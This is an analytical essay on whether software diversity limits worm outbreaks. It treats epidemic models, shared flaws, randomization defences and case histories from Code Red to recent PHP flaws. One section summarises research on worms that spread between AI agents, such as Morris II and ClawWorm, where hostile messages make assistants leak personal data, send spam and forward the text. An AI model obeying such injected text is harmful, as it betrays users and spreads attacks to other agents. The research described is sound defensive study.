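| 4 | 25% | 1.25 | 5% |
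| 5 | 20% | 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.5 | 0% |

A cap protects only the hosts that lack the flaw, but a threshold also protects hosts that have it, much as an unvaccinated child is fairly safe in a town where almost everyone else is vaccinated. With five platforms, a fifth of all hosts are vulnerable, and nearly all of these avoid infection because too many of the worm's attempts reach machines it cannot infect.

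Adding a second exploit to a worm weakens this protection more than it weakens a cap. The cap doubles. With five platforms, however, the reproduction number rises from 1 to 2, and a worm that would have died out instead infects 20% of all hosts at any given time. To stay at the threshold, defenders need five platforms for every exploit the attacker has.

The threshold also depends on how quickly people clean their machines. At its measured speed, each copy of Slammer initially infected another host about every 12 seconds. Even if owners had cleaned their machines within an hour on average, R would have been nearly 300, and stopping the worm would have taken nearly 300 platforms. For Code Red, the figure is 43 if cleaning takes a day on average. R is therefore as low as 5 only if the worm is slow or machines are cleaned very quickly. The reproduction number is βm/(δk), so halving the cleaning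 time lowers it as much as doubling the number of platforms, and may well cost less.

The last column of the table can also mislead, because it counts only the hosts infected at one moment. If cleaned machines can catch the worm again, almost every vulnerable host eventually catches it when the worm is above the threshold, so the cap is a better guide to the loss from a worm that destroys files. If owners patch machines as they clean them, no host is infected twice, and the fraction z of vulnerable hosts that the worm ever infects satisfies the standard formula z = 1 − e^(−Rsz). With four platforms, z is 37%, which is about 9% of all hosts and well below the cap of 25%. A mixture that falls well short of the diversity needed to reach the threshold gives little protection beyond the cap. With two platforms, for example, z is 89%, or 45% of all hosts, compared with a cap of 50%.

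The threshold also gives little protection against an attacker who starts with many machines. Below it, each initial infection produces an average of 1/(1 − Rs) infected hosts, including the first. With ten platforms, that average is two. An attacker who starts with 50,000 captured machines on the vulnerable platform would therefore end up with about 100,000, if the platform has far more hosts than that.

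Kooij and van der Molen applied the threshold to market shares from the third quarter of 2010. Windows had 88% of the machines used to browse the web, so a Windows worm needed an R of 1.13 to persist. For Mac OS, with just under 7%, the figure was 14.7, and for Linux it was 93. On these numbers, a Mac worm had to be 13 times as infectious as a Windows worm to survive. This, along with attackers' lack of interest, may help explain why minority systems saw so few worms. But Kooij and van der Molen treated every copy of Windows as equally vulnerable, and they thought market-share statistics were too variable for firm conclusions.

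They also showed that a neglected minority of machines can keep a worm circulating among well-defended ones. Suppose 20% of hosts are never cleaned, while the other 80% are so well defended that their R is 0.5. If the well-defended hosts were on their own, the infection would die out. In the mixed population, every neglected host ends up permanently infected and keeps attacking the rest, and about 13% of the well-defended hosts are infected at any time.

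### Worms that follow links

A random scanner can try any host on the public internet. Other worms spread through address books, shared folders or saved logins, so they can move only to machines that the infected host has some connection with. How far these worms spread depends on where each platform is in the network of connections, as well as how many hosts run it.

A network can be laid out like a chessboard, with each host linked only to the hosts beside, above and below it. If the hosts on white squares run one platform and those on black squares run another, no host shares a platform with its neighbours. A worm that can exploit only one of the platforms infects its first host and stops there, even though half the hosts have the flaw.

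If owners choose their platforms at random instead, some neighbours will run the same platform, and chains of matching neighbours form clusters. A worm with one exploit can infect at most the cluster it starts in. Percolation theory is the mathematics of such clusters. Garcia-Lebron, Myers and colleagues (2018) point out in *Node Diversification in Complex Networks by Decentralized Coloring* that choosing at random among k platforms is equivalent to keeping each host in the network with probability 1/k.

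The size of the clusters changes abruptly with k. In a randomly wired network where hosts have d links on average, a worm that reaches a new host finds about d further links, and about d/k of them lead to hosts on the same platform. All the clusters are small if d/k is below 1, but above 1 a giant cluster contains a large part of the platform's hosts. A network with an average of 15 links per host therefore needs about 15 platforms to keep all the clusters small.

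A network needs fewer varieties of software if they are placed carefully. O'Donnell and Sethu treated placement as colouring a map so that no two neighbouring countries match. In *On achieving software diversity for improved network security using distributed coloring algorithms* (2004), they tested several methods of assigning software on a network reconstructed from their university's email logs. Combinations of methods withstood attack better than any single method. In *Software Diversity as a Defense against Viral Propagation* (2005), they found that even random assignment raises the epidemic threshold, and that planned assignment raises it further.

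Garcia-Lebron and colleagues used a method that needs no central planner. Each host starts on a random platform. The program then picks hosts one at a time, and any host that matches a neighbour switches to the platform least common among its neighbours. On a simulated network of 1,000 hosts with about 15 links each, ten platforms were enough to remove essentially every link between matching hosts. Assigning platforms at random would require about 15 platforms just to break up the giant cluster of matching hosts. On a real email network of 1,133 university members, a few platforms broke the network into small pieces.

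They also found that tightly knit groups are harder to diversify. This is a problem for offices, which are tightly knit and have their own reasons to buy one kind of computer. Each "switch" in the simulation would also mean replacing someone's operating system. Zhang, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Resilient Networks*, instead changed the network's links, cutting those that expose a host to similar or badly flawed neighbours and adding safer ones. In simulations on three real networks, this reduced the damage much more than reassigning the software did. The nearest everyday equivalent is a firewall rule that stops laptops in an office from connecting to one another.

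Arranging different software across hosts does not help against a worm that scans at random, because it can reach any host directly from any other. On the chessboard, a worm that could jump to any square would infect half the board however the colours were arranged.

### Hubs

The rule that d platforms are enough fails when a few hosts have far more links than the rest. A worm following a link is more likely to reach a well-connected host because more links lead there.

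If every host has ten links, a worm that arrives along one of them can try nine others, so ten randomly assigned platforms keep the clusters small. If 1% of the hosts have 1,000 links each instead, the average only doubles, to about 20, but half of all links now lead to one of these hubs. A worm that follows a random link then finds about 507 further links on average, and more than 500 platforms are needed to contain it. The general formula for the average number of further links is ⟨d²⟩/⟨d⟩ − 1, where ⟨d⟩ is the average number of links per host and ⟨d²⟩ is the average of its square. Hubs make this number large because they increase ⟨d²⟩ far more than ⟨d⟩.

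Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, examined an extreme case: networks in which many hosts have few links and a few hosts have enormous numbers. In the type they studied, the mean squared number of links per host, ⟨d²⟩, grows without bound as the network grows, and the epidemic threshold falls to zero. A virus can then persist no matter how slowly it spreads.

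Records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000 are puzzling. Typical strains survived for six to 14 months, long after antivirus software could remove them, yet they never infected more than a tiny fraction of computers. In an ordinary model, this happens only if a virus is barely above the epidemic threshold, and it would be a strange coincidence for so many viruses to be there.

When the threshold is zero, adding platforms can't eradicate a worm, but it can make the worm rare. For a slow virus, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's formula gives an infected share of about 2e^(−2/(dλ)), where d is the average number of links per host and λ is the infection rate along each link divided by the cleaning rate. With six links and a λ of 0.1, about 7% of hosts are infected. If owners choose at random between two platforms, half of each host's links lead to the other platform, which has the same effect as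 halving λ. The formula then gives an infected share of about 0.25% among hosts on the vulnerable platform.

It is doubtful that real networks lack a threshold. Eguíluz and Klemm, in *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks*, found that a threshold can return when a host's neighbours are also linked to one another and the numbers of links at connected hosts are correlated, as they are in maps of the internet. Real networks are also finite, so no host has unlimited links. The practical lesson about hubs applies whether or not there is a threshold. The 2007 survey *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* mentions a model in which immunising 20% of the hubs prevented infection. In the example with 1,000-link hubs, securing the hubs, which are 1% of hosts, would return the number of platforms needed to about ten.

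### The average and the tail

These calculations take the attacker's exploits as given, but nobody knows in advance which platforms will have a wormable flaw. Suppose k platforms each run an equal share of the hosts, and each has an independent probability p of losing all its hosts to a worm in a given year. Each platform then contributes p/k to the expected share of hosts lost, so the total is p for any k, while the probability of losing everything is p^k. The firm split between two operating systems, with its 1% chance of losing everything, is the case k = 2.

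With p = 0.1, moving from one platform to five changes the odds as follows:

| Share of hosts lost in a year | One platform | Five platforms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 59% |
| 20% | – | 33% |
| 40% | – | 7.3% |
| 60% | – | 0.8% |
| 80% | – | 0.045% |
| All | 10% | 0.001% |

The average loss is 10% in both columns. Diversity makes total loss 10,000 times less likely but raises the chance of losing something from 10% to 41%.

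Whether that is a good trade depends on how harm grows with the number of hosts lost. If harm is proportional to that number, expected harm is the same in both cases. But a society that loses every computer is probably much more than five times worse off than one that loses a fifth of them, because it has nothing left to recover with. If harm grows with the square of the share lost, diversity reduces expected harm from 10% of the worst case to 2.8%. In a firm whose machines all trust one another, so that losing one platform means losing them all, diversity instead raises expected harm to 41% of the worst case.

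The one-in-100,000 chance of total loss depends heavily on the platforms failing independently. Suppose that all five contain the same small component, that each year there is a 1% chance of a worm exploiting a flaw in it, and that each platform's overall risk is still 10%. The average loss stays the same, but the chance of losing everything rises to just over 1%, a thousand times higher than before, and 50 platforms with the same component would do no better than five. The independent calculation is roughly right only if the annual chance of such a worm is below one in 100,000.

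Financial risk calculations have the same floor. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calculates the capital a firm should hold against the worst losses from its AI agents, at the 99% level. The firm should hold $2,245 for a single agent. With 256 independent agents, the amount falls to $153 per agent, but if they all share one base model, it stops falling at $782 per agent.

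Real platforms are also far from equal in size. Hernandez-Castro and Rossman (2013), in *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security*, calculated that the three desktop operating system families of June 2013 were only as diverse as 1.39 equally common ones. Windows had 91.5% of the market, so the chance of losing more than nine-tenths of all desktops was still about equal to the chance of a flaw in Windows.

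### What the models assume

All these models rely on three assumptions:

- Independence: platforms have separate flaws, and an exploit for one does not work on another.
- Fixed exploits: m does not change during an outbreak.
- Equal reachability: an infected host is as likely to reach one host as any other. The network models relax this one.

Shared flaws can remove the threshold. Suppose an exploit written for one platform also works on a fraction f of the hosts on the others. The susceptible share is then 1/k + f(1 − 1/k), which never falls below f however many platforms there are. A worm with an R of 5 dies out only if the susceptible share is 20% or less, so if f is 20% or more, no number of platforms will stop it. *Software Diversity for Improved Network Security* accounts for vulnerabilities that products share and searches for the arrangement of software that best withstands them.

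The worm's exploits can also change. For an adaptive worm like the one Guan and colleagues built, m can grow as the worm spreads. Defenders can change their software too. In *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Dynamic Network Diversity*, Chen, Cam and Xu (2021) simulated networks whose owners kept swapping one version of a program for another. Swapping on a schedule improved security only if it was widespread and frequent, which made it expensive. Swapping in response to detected attacks worked much better in most cases, though Chen and colleagues warn that the results may depend on their chosen settings.

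The assumption that all machines are equally reachable fails when a worm scans nearby addresses more often than distant ones. Code Red II, which appeared in August 2001, drew three-eighths of its targets from the block of about 65,000 addresses around the infected host, half from a larger surrounding block, and only one-eighth from the internet at large. Local scanning matters when a country's firms use different platforms but each firm standardises on one. If every firm picks one of five platforms, the national susceptible share is 20%, but once a worm gets into a firm on the vulnerable platform and scans locally, every machine around it is susceptible. With an R of 5, the worm would be at the threshold if it scanned the whole country evenly, but far above it inside that firm.

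## What counts as real diversity

A hospital might run Ubuntu on half of its servers and Red Hat on the other half. Both products use the Linux kernel, the core program that controls the machine, so a worm that exploits a kernel flaw could infect all of the servers as if they were one platform. The servers act as two platforms if the worm exploits a flaw in a tool that only Red Hat includes, because it can then infect only half of them. Epidemic models assume that hosts on different platforms have different flaws, and different brand names are poor evidence that two products meet this assumption.

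### Counting platforms

Even a count of truly separate platforms overstates diversity when one of them dominates. Ecologists have the same problem with species, and they deal with it by calculating an effective number, which is how many equally common species would be as diverse as the real mixture. For software, let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of hosts on each platform. Then:

effective number of platforms = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

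The sum of the squared platform shares is the chance that two hosts picked at random run the same platform. With k equally common platforms, it is 1/k, so the effective number of platforms is k.

The accountancy firm's 40 hosts run five platforms, with shares of 75%, 15%, 5%, 2.5% and 2.5%. The squares of these shares add up to 0.589, so the effective number of platforms is 1.7. Replacing the television with another brand would not change that number. Moving half of the laptops to a different operating system would nearly double it, to 3.3.

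If attackers choose platforms in proportion to their popularity, the sum of squares is the average share of hosts that a worm with one exploit could infect. For the firm, that is 59%. The most such a worm could infect is still the largest platform's share, 75%.

Hernandez-Castro and Rossman used a different effective number, based on entropy, which gives more weight to rare platforms. Their figure of 1.39 for desktops in 2013 would be 1.19 using the sum of squares. By their measure, the world's 500 fastest supercomputers were less diverse than desktops, at 1.27, because nearly all of them ran Linux. Linux is free and no company has a monopoly on it, so breaking up monopolies would not have prevented that monoculture.

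Both measures depend on what counts as a separate platform. When Hernandez-Castro and Rossman counted each version of Windows and Mac OS separately, their figure for desktops rose to 3.97. They thought the true figure was probably much closer to 1.39, because the versions share millions of lines of code.

A single shared component can remove most of the diversity in a population. Suppose a country has five equally common operating systems, and four of them include the same library, a package of ready-made code that other programs call on. For flaws in that library, the hosts form two groups, 80% with it and 20% without. The effective number falls from five to 1/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 1.5. If all five systems include the library, the effective number is one. Each layer of software therefore has its own effective number, and a worm's author can attack whichever layer is most uniform.

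### Programs written separately

Programmers who share no code can still make the same mistake. Engineers studied this problem long before the argument over Windows, because some safety systems rely on separately written programs failing on different inputs. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together on one input in a billion.

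The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 study, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed in the million tests, and the others were right more than 99% of the time.

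Knight and Leveson then used each version's failure rate to calculate how often two or more would fail on the same input if the versions failed independently. That probability is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the probability that no version fails and P₁ is the probability that exactly one does. Over a million tests, this comes to about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed.

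The shared mistakes appeared at both universities, so a common teacher could not explain them. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in pure mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. About half the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others and that people make similar mistakes on them. They stressed that they had tested only one small problem and had not shown N-version programming to be useless. Supporters of the method attacked the paper anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misstating it.

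Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the 1986 specification to agents running 23 models and obtained 48 programs that passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected by chance. Changing the programming language or the agent did not remove the overlap. Many programs made the same mistake of computing the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. If companies increasingly let similar models write their code, their products may share flaws even if none of them copied code.

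Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But the worst groups failed on 419 inputs because their members shared a mistake.

Such overlaps matter more when an attacker chooses the input than when inputs are random. In the 1986 experiment, only about one input in 800 made two or more programs fail, so random inputs would rarely cause a joint failure. An attacker can search for one of those inputs and then send it to every host. But a wrong answer about a circle is not a security vulnerability, and neither experiment measured how often an attacker can break into separately written programs in the same way.

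### Flaws that operating systems share

Public vulnerability lists give more direct evidence. In *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) counted how many of 2,270 flaws reported in 11 server operating systems between 1994 and 2011 affected more than one system.

Their counts make it possible to correct the effective number for shared flaws. The uncorrected version asks whether two random hosts run the same platform. The corrected version asks whether a flaw picked at random from one host's platform also affects the other host. If half of the hosts run system A and half run system B, that chance is:

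1/2 + 1/4 × (share of A's flaws found in B + share of B's flaws found in A)

One divided by this chance is the effective number. It is two if the systems share no flaws and one if they share them all. Four of the pairs that Garcia and colleagues counted give these results:

| Half-and-half mixture | Flaws in each | Flaws in both | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian and Windows 2003 | 213 and 560 | 1 | 1.99 |
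| Debian and Red Hat | 213 and 444 | 66 | 1.63 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 153 and 279 | 57 | 1.55 |
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 560 and 334 | 282 | 1.19 |

Windows and Debian, a version of Linux, are almost completely separate platforms, but two successive versions of Windows provide little more diversity than one. This supports Hernandez-Castro and Rossman's suspicion about counting versions.

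Most of these flaws are no use to a worm, because many require an account on the machine or affect optional applications. When Garcia and colleagues left those out, 21 of the 55 pairs of systems shared no flaws. Only seven flaws in 18 years affected four or more systems, and three of those let an attacker take control remotely. The most widespread flaw affected six systems. It was in how they handled basic internet connections, and it let an attacker knock a machine offline but not take it over.

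The figures for Linux are probably too favourable. The American government's vulnerability database lists the Linux kernel separately from the products that contain it. In *From Analysing Operating System Vulnerabilities to Designing Multiversion Intrusion-Tolerant Architectures* (2019), Gorbenko, Romanovsky and colleagues suspected that Garcia and colleagues had overlooked this. Gorbenko's team included the kernel in its own count for 2012 to 2017 and found that Ubuntu and Novell's SUSE shared 330 flaws, about four-fifths of SUSE's total. Of these, 301 came from the kernel. Windows shared no flaws with the other five systems the team examined.

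Flaws persist from one version of Windows to the next. Of 165 flaws that Gorbenko and colleagues found listed for Windows Server 2016, 123 also affected the 2012 version and 23 affected Windows Vista.

Counts like these can overstate or understate the risk that systems share. Garcia and colleagues assumed that one exploit would work on every system with a listed flaw, but an attacker might need a different one for each. The counts also leave out shared flaws that nobody has discovered yet, which are the ones that matter for a zero-day attack.

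### When more versions do not help

Running several versions of a program may not make a network safer, even if the versions share no flaws. Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021) simulated attacks on a network of 2,003 computers in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*. They could vary how many versions of each program existed, how likely each version was to have a flaw and how many of the flaws the attacker could exploit.

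Running ten versions of each program instead of one did not reduce the damage from an attacker who had an exploit for every flaw. The attacker still compromised about the same share of applications and operating systems, but needed nearly ten times as many exploits to do it.

Using more versions reduced the damage when the number of exploits was fixed. In one set of runs, each version had a 20% chance of a flaw and the attacker had two exploits per program. Ten versions would contain about two flaws, so the attacker could still exploit all of them. The benefit appeared only with more than ten versions and grew more slowly after about 60. When versions shared flaws, the attacker needed fewer exploits to compromise the same machines.

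The quality of the versions mattered as much as their number. In the worst case, a diverse network whose programs each had a 20% chance of a flaw suffered one and a half times as much damage as a uniform network whose programs had a 10% chance. In another run, moving half the computers to an operating system twice as likely to be flawed raised the share of compromised applications from 37% to 45%. These results support the objection that less popular systems help only if they are reasonably secure.

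Chen and colleagues also report that diversifying applications, libraries and operating systems together cut the damage by 39%. But they assumed the diverse software was half as likely to have a flaw as the uniform software, so the improvement cannot all come from diversity. A clearer benefit was that damage rose gradually as the attacker acquired exploits, whereas a single exploit could cause a sudden jump in the uniform network. Diversity gives the same protection against extreme losses in the simple probability model.

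The simulated network was partly guesswork. Its layout was invented, and each program was assumed to have at most one flaw. The results are best read as a list of conditions under which diversity can fail. One condition is an attacker who has an exploit for every program, and an adaptive worm would bring attackers closer to that.

### Hidden monocultures

Owners often discover that their systems share a component only when it fails. In December 2021, security teams learned of a flaw in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to record events. The flaw, called Log4Shell, let an attacker take over a program by getting it to record a particular kind of text. Java programs run on Windows, Linux and Mac OS, so a mix of operating systems gave little protection.

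Wetter and Ringland, of Google, estimated in *Understanding the Impact of Apache Log4j Vulnerability* (2021) that more than 17,000 Java packages were affected, about 4% of those in the main public collection. Most of them used Log4j only through another package. A computer could therefore have the flaw even if its owner had never chosen Log4j or heard of it.

Log4Shell did not lead to a worm on the scale of Code Red. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted, though it expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. One possible reason is that programs log different things in different places, so attackers had to adapt their methods to each product. If so, variety among the programs gave some protection even though they shared a flaw.

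On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its own protective software, and Windows machines that installed it crashed and could not restart normally. No attacker or worm was involved. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment.

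Mac and Linux machines with CrowdStrike's software kept working, so firms with a mixture of operating systems did better in this case. But by the usual measure, market share, there was hardly a monoculture. The 1% included many machines that large organisations use for important work, such as checking in passengers. A country that wants to know how much it could lose should calculate diversity for each essential service, as well as for all its computers.

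Shai-Hulud, which appeared in September 2025, was a true worm, but it spread through software packages and developers' accounts. It infected npm, a public collection of JavaScript components that programmers download. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm stole the developer's credentials and used them to publish infected versions of that developer's packages. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reported that the worm had compromised more than 500 packages. A second version spread further in November.

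Shai-Hulud's victims shared a distribution system that accepted whatever an account holder published, and a habit of installing updates automatically. The worm did not need a flaw in anyone's operating system, so a development team with five operating systems would have had an effective number of one if everyone on it used the same packages.

The flaws in PHP that came to light in October 2026 were closer to the classic case. PHP, a programming language, powers some 70% of websites, according to Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026). However varied the other 30% are, the effective number cannot be more than 1/0.49, or about two. WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, three popular systems for running websites, all run on PHP. As Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) noted, the flaws were in PHP itself, so sites built with any of the three could be vulnerable, even if their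 owners don't think of themselves as PHP users.

The PHP flaws were more than a decade old. Whittaker reports that researchers noticed several bugs in 2024 but thought nobody could exploit them, so the bugs stayed in place until a team at the security company Calif developed working exploits with help from AI. The two critical flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, which is what a worm needs. Differences between PHP versions gave little protection. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) lists corrected releases for four version lines, from 8.2 to 8.5.

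Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dated the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the fixes came out on 21 October. He also reported mass activity soon after the release, when many servers were running outdated versions. On the evening of the release, Recorded Future found that the available reports did not establish how many attacks had succeeded, and that some of the supposed exploits in circulation worked while others did not.

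Five days later, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, described a worldwide rush to install the patches, and by 30 October Whittaker judged that site owners had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. Some danger remained, since Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, reported a further flaw that would not get an emergency patch. The episode therefore shows how many sites one exploit might have reached, without establishing that a worm would have reached them.

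### Worms among AI agents

Many companies now use AI agents, programs in which a language model reads messages and takes actions such as sending email. Agents built on the same model tend to react to the same text in the same way. Text that causes an agent to pass it on can act as a worm and spread between agents whatever operating systems they run on, unlike AI-driven worms that break into ordinary hosts.

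*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes Morris II, a worm that spreads between AI email assistants. In a laboratory, the researchers sent hostile messages to assistants they had built on existing models. The assistants leaked personal data or sent spam, and passed the hostile text on to other assistants, which did the same. The worm worked with three models from different developers, so choosing a different model did not guarantee safety. The researchers' filter caught every copy of the worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages.

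*ClawWorm* (2026) describes a similar attack on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents on one's own machine. In a controlled test, a single message was enough to start an infection that survived restarts and spread from agent to agent. The attack's success rate depended heavily on which model the agent used.

For these worms, a platform is a combination of model and framework. Suppose 20 companies sell equally popular assistants, and 14 of them use one developer's model while the other six use another's. The effective number of models is then only 1.7. Even that could overstate the diversity if the two models share weaknesses. Zou, Wang and colleagues found in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) that hostile text developed on openly available models often worked on commercial ones too.

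### Making identical programs different

Forrest and colleagues proposed artificial diversity as a remedy for populations of hosts that all run the same program. It randomly changes each host's copy without removing the shared flaws, and in principle these changes could give every host a different platform.

The most common method is the random memory layout that Microsoft adopted for Windows Vista. It works against memory-corruption flaws, like the one in the accountancy firm's file-sharing program. An exploit for such a flaw diverts the program to instructions the attacker has chosen, so the attacker needs their memory address. A wrong guess usually just crashes the program.

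How much protection this gives depends on the number of possible positions. With b random bits there are 2^b positions, and a single guess works with probability 1/2^b. Shacham, Page and colleagues tested such a defence on a 32-bit Linux machine in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (2004). Such machines have little room for randomness, and this one used only 16 random bits, or 65,536 positions. An attacker who could keep guessing took control of the machine's web server in 216 seconds on average.

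Repeated guessing worked because the server replaced each crashed process with a copy that had the same layout, so the attacker could eliminate positions one by one. That takes about 33,000 guesses on average. Choosing a new layout after every crash would only double the average, to about 66,000. Using more bits to randomize the layout helps far more. Shacham and colleagues recommended 64-bit machines, which have at least 40 bits available for randomization. At the same rate of guessing, an attacker would need about 115 years.

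Even 16 bits of randomness would greatly slow a worm that made only one guess at each host. Slammer's doubling time, for example, would have risen from 8.5 seconds to more than six days. But a worm that kept guessing at each host until it succeeded would need only a few more minutes per host, and Shacham and colleagues concluded that on 32-bit machines the defence slows worms only slightly.

An attacker may not have to guess addresses, because some flaws let an outsider read small pieces of a program's memory. If one of those pieces contains an address, the attacker can often calculate where the surrounding code is, since randomization moves each large block of code as a unit. A 64-bit machine then gives little more protection than a 32-bit one. The worm needs a flaw that leaks memory contents as well as its main exploit, but it can use the same two flaws on every host.

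Randomised instruction sets protect against a narrower range of attacks. Each host encodes its programs with a secret key and decodes them as they run. If an attacker inserts code without knowing the key, the host decodes it into nonsense, and the program normally crashes. The method does nothing against an attacker who reuses instructions already in the program. An attacker may also be able to find the key by repeated guessing. *Where's the FEEB?* (Sovarel, Evans and Paul, 2005) showed that a worm could work out enough of the key to infect a protected server in about six minutes.

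A compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's text into a runnable program, can also vary each copy by reordering functions, choosing different but equivalent instructions or adding harmless padding. Because the internal arrangement differs between copies, an attacker learns much less from one leaked address than if whole blocks moved together. But Snow, Monrose and colleagues showed in *Just-In-Time Code Reuse* (2013) that an attacker who can read memory repeatedly can map the altered program while it runs and tailor an attack to it. Varied copies also make support harder, since patches and crash reports usually depend on everyone having the same file.

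Replacing the copies regularly limits how long leaked information stays useful. Garcia and colleagues describe a system by Roeder and Schneider that periodically restarts each server with a newly varied version of its program. Periodic restarts would do little against a worm that reads the layout and completes its attack within seconds.

All of these methods change how a program looks to an attacker while preserving what it does. They therefore don't protect against logic flaws, in which the program runs as written but was written to allow something it shouldn't. Log4Shell, for example, let attackers exploit a feature that Log4j's developers had added deliberately, and that feature would have worked the same way in every randomised copy.

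Differences in memory layout don't stop an attacker who has a valid password. The Shai-Hulud worm published its packages through real developers' accounts. If a million routers still have the same factory password, a worm that carries that password can log in to all of them, even if no two have the same memory layout.

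## What past worms reached and what stopped them

A worm that infects every host with the flaw it exploits has reached the limit set by host diversity. If it stops while many vulnerable hosts remain, something else stopped it, such as a patch, a firewall or a choice by its author. Past worms ended in both ways, so their histories are a rough test of how much diversity has mattered.

The test is rough partly because infection counts are inaccurate. Researchers usually count the internet addresses that send a worm's traffic. This can make counts too high, because one computer may use several addresses in a week. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, recorded two million addresses spreading the Code Red worm between 2 and 16 August 2001, but never more than 143,000 in any ten minutes. Counts can also be too low, because all the infected machines in an office may share one address.

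### Worms that ran out of hosts

Code Red could infect only computers running IIS, Microsoft's web server, without a patch released on 26 June 2001. The first version appeared on 12 July and spread slowly because a programming mistake made every copy work through the same list of addresses, so new copies kept trying machines that older copies had already tried. A version that chose addresses properly at random appeared on 19 July and infected 359,104 hosts in under 14 hours.

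Code Red's author had programmed it to stop spreading at midnight and attack the White House website instead. Moore and colleagues thought it would otherwise have infected more hosts, but the rate of new infections was already falling. If Weaver and colleagues were right that the worm had found nearly every vulnerable server open to the public internet, the midnight cutoff prevented few infections.

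Moore and colleagues suspected that many of the infected machines were office desktops whose users did not know they were running a web server. The number of active infections rose at about eight in the morning local time and fell in the evening, when people switched off their computers. Had the web server been off by default, those desktops would have been safe without a change of operating system.

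The worm started spreading again on 1 August and infected about 275,000 hosts that day, three-quarters of the July total. By then about 32% of the original victims had the patch, and that share rose to 64% only after the second outbreak began. The vulnerable population therefore seems to have shrunk much less before August than Staniford and colleagues inferred from the worm's slower growth.

Slammer, which spread in January 2003, could infect only computers running Microsoft's SQL Server 2000 or the smaller desktop version of the same database engine. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. The true number was higher because mistakes in the worm's random-number generator confined each copy to part of the internet, so some copies never tried an address the researchers were watching. Geer and colleagues wrote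 that Slammer and Nimda had attacked "millions" of Windows computers. Nimda's count was over 1.3 million, so "millions" was generous even for the combined total and misleading about Slammer.

Slammer ran out of vulnerable hosts before network operators began to filter its traffic. Filtering was unusually easy because the traffic went to a port that hardly anyone needed across the internet. If Slammer had attacked web servers, a similar filter might have done more harm than the worm.

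The Witty worm could infect a much smaller population of hosts. It attacked firewall products from one company, Internet Security Systems, on the evening of 19 March 2004, a day after the company announced the flaw and released corrected versions. Shannon and Moore estimated in *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (2004) that it infected at most 12,000 hosts, nearly all the vulnerable ones, in about 45 minutes.

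Witty had 12,000 targets among 4.3 billion addresses, so a random guess had about one chance in 358,000 of finding one. At the average speed of 357 packets a second, an infected machine would have needed about 17 minutes to find each victim. Witty avoided a slow start because 110 hosts were spreading it within ten seconds, and 160 within 30. Growing from one host to 12,000 takes between 13 and 14 doublings, and starting from 160 skips the first seven. Shannon and Moore concluded that the worm's author had a list of vulnerable machines or already controlled some.

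Witty also destroyed its own hosts. After every 20,000 packets it overwrote a random part of the hard disk, and half the infected machines had stopped sending packets within 12 hours. This makes the count of 12,000 infected machines uncertain. Mikko (2004), in *Witty once more*, a post from the security company F-Secure, thought it was too low, because some machines crashed before anyone saw their traffic and others were behind further firewalls. Bakos (2004), in *UDP port 4000 traffic*, noted that most businesses had closed for the weekend, and expected more infections when company laptops came back on Monday.

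Shannon told the San Diego Supercomputer Center that the Witty worm had shown that using uncommon software does not keep people safe from worms, as they often assume it will. The victims had bought a security product, and hardly any of them could have installed the patch in a day. The worm infected only people with the flawed program, so the program's rarity limited the total number of victims even though it did not protect the people who used it.

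Code Red, Slammer and Witty therefore support the claim that a worm with a fixed set of exploits stops spreading when it runs out of suitable hosts. They give less support to the 2003 report's focus on operating systems. All three attacked software on Windows, but the vast majority of Windows machines escaped infection because they did not run the targeted program, had the patch or were out of reach. As Ranum had argued, most of the diversity that limited the worms was among machines within the supposed monoculture.

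### Weaknesses that different machines share

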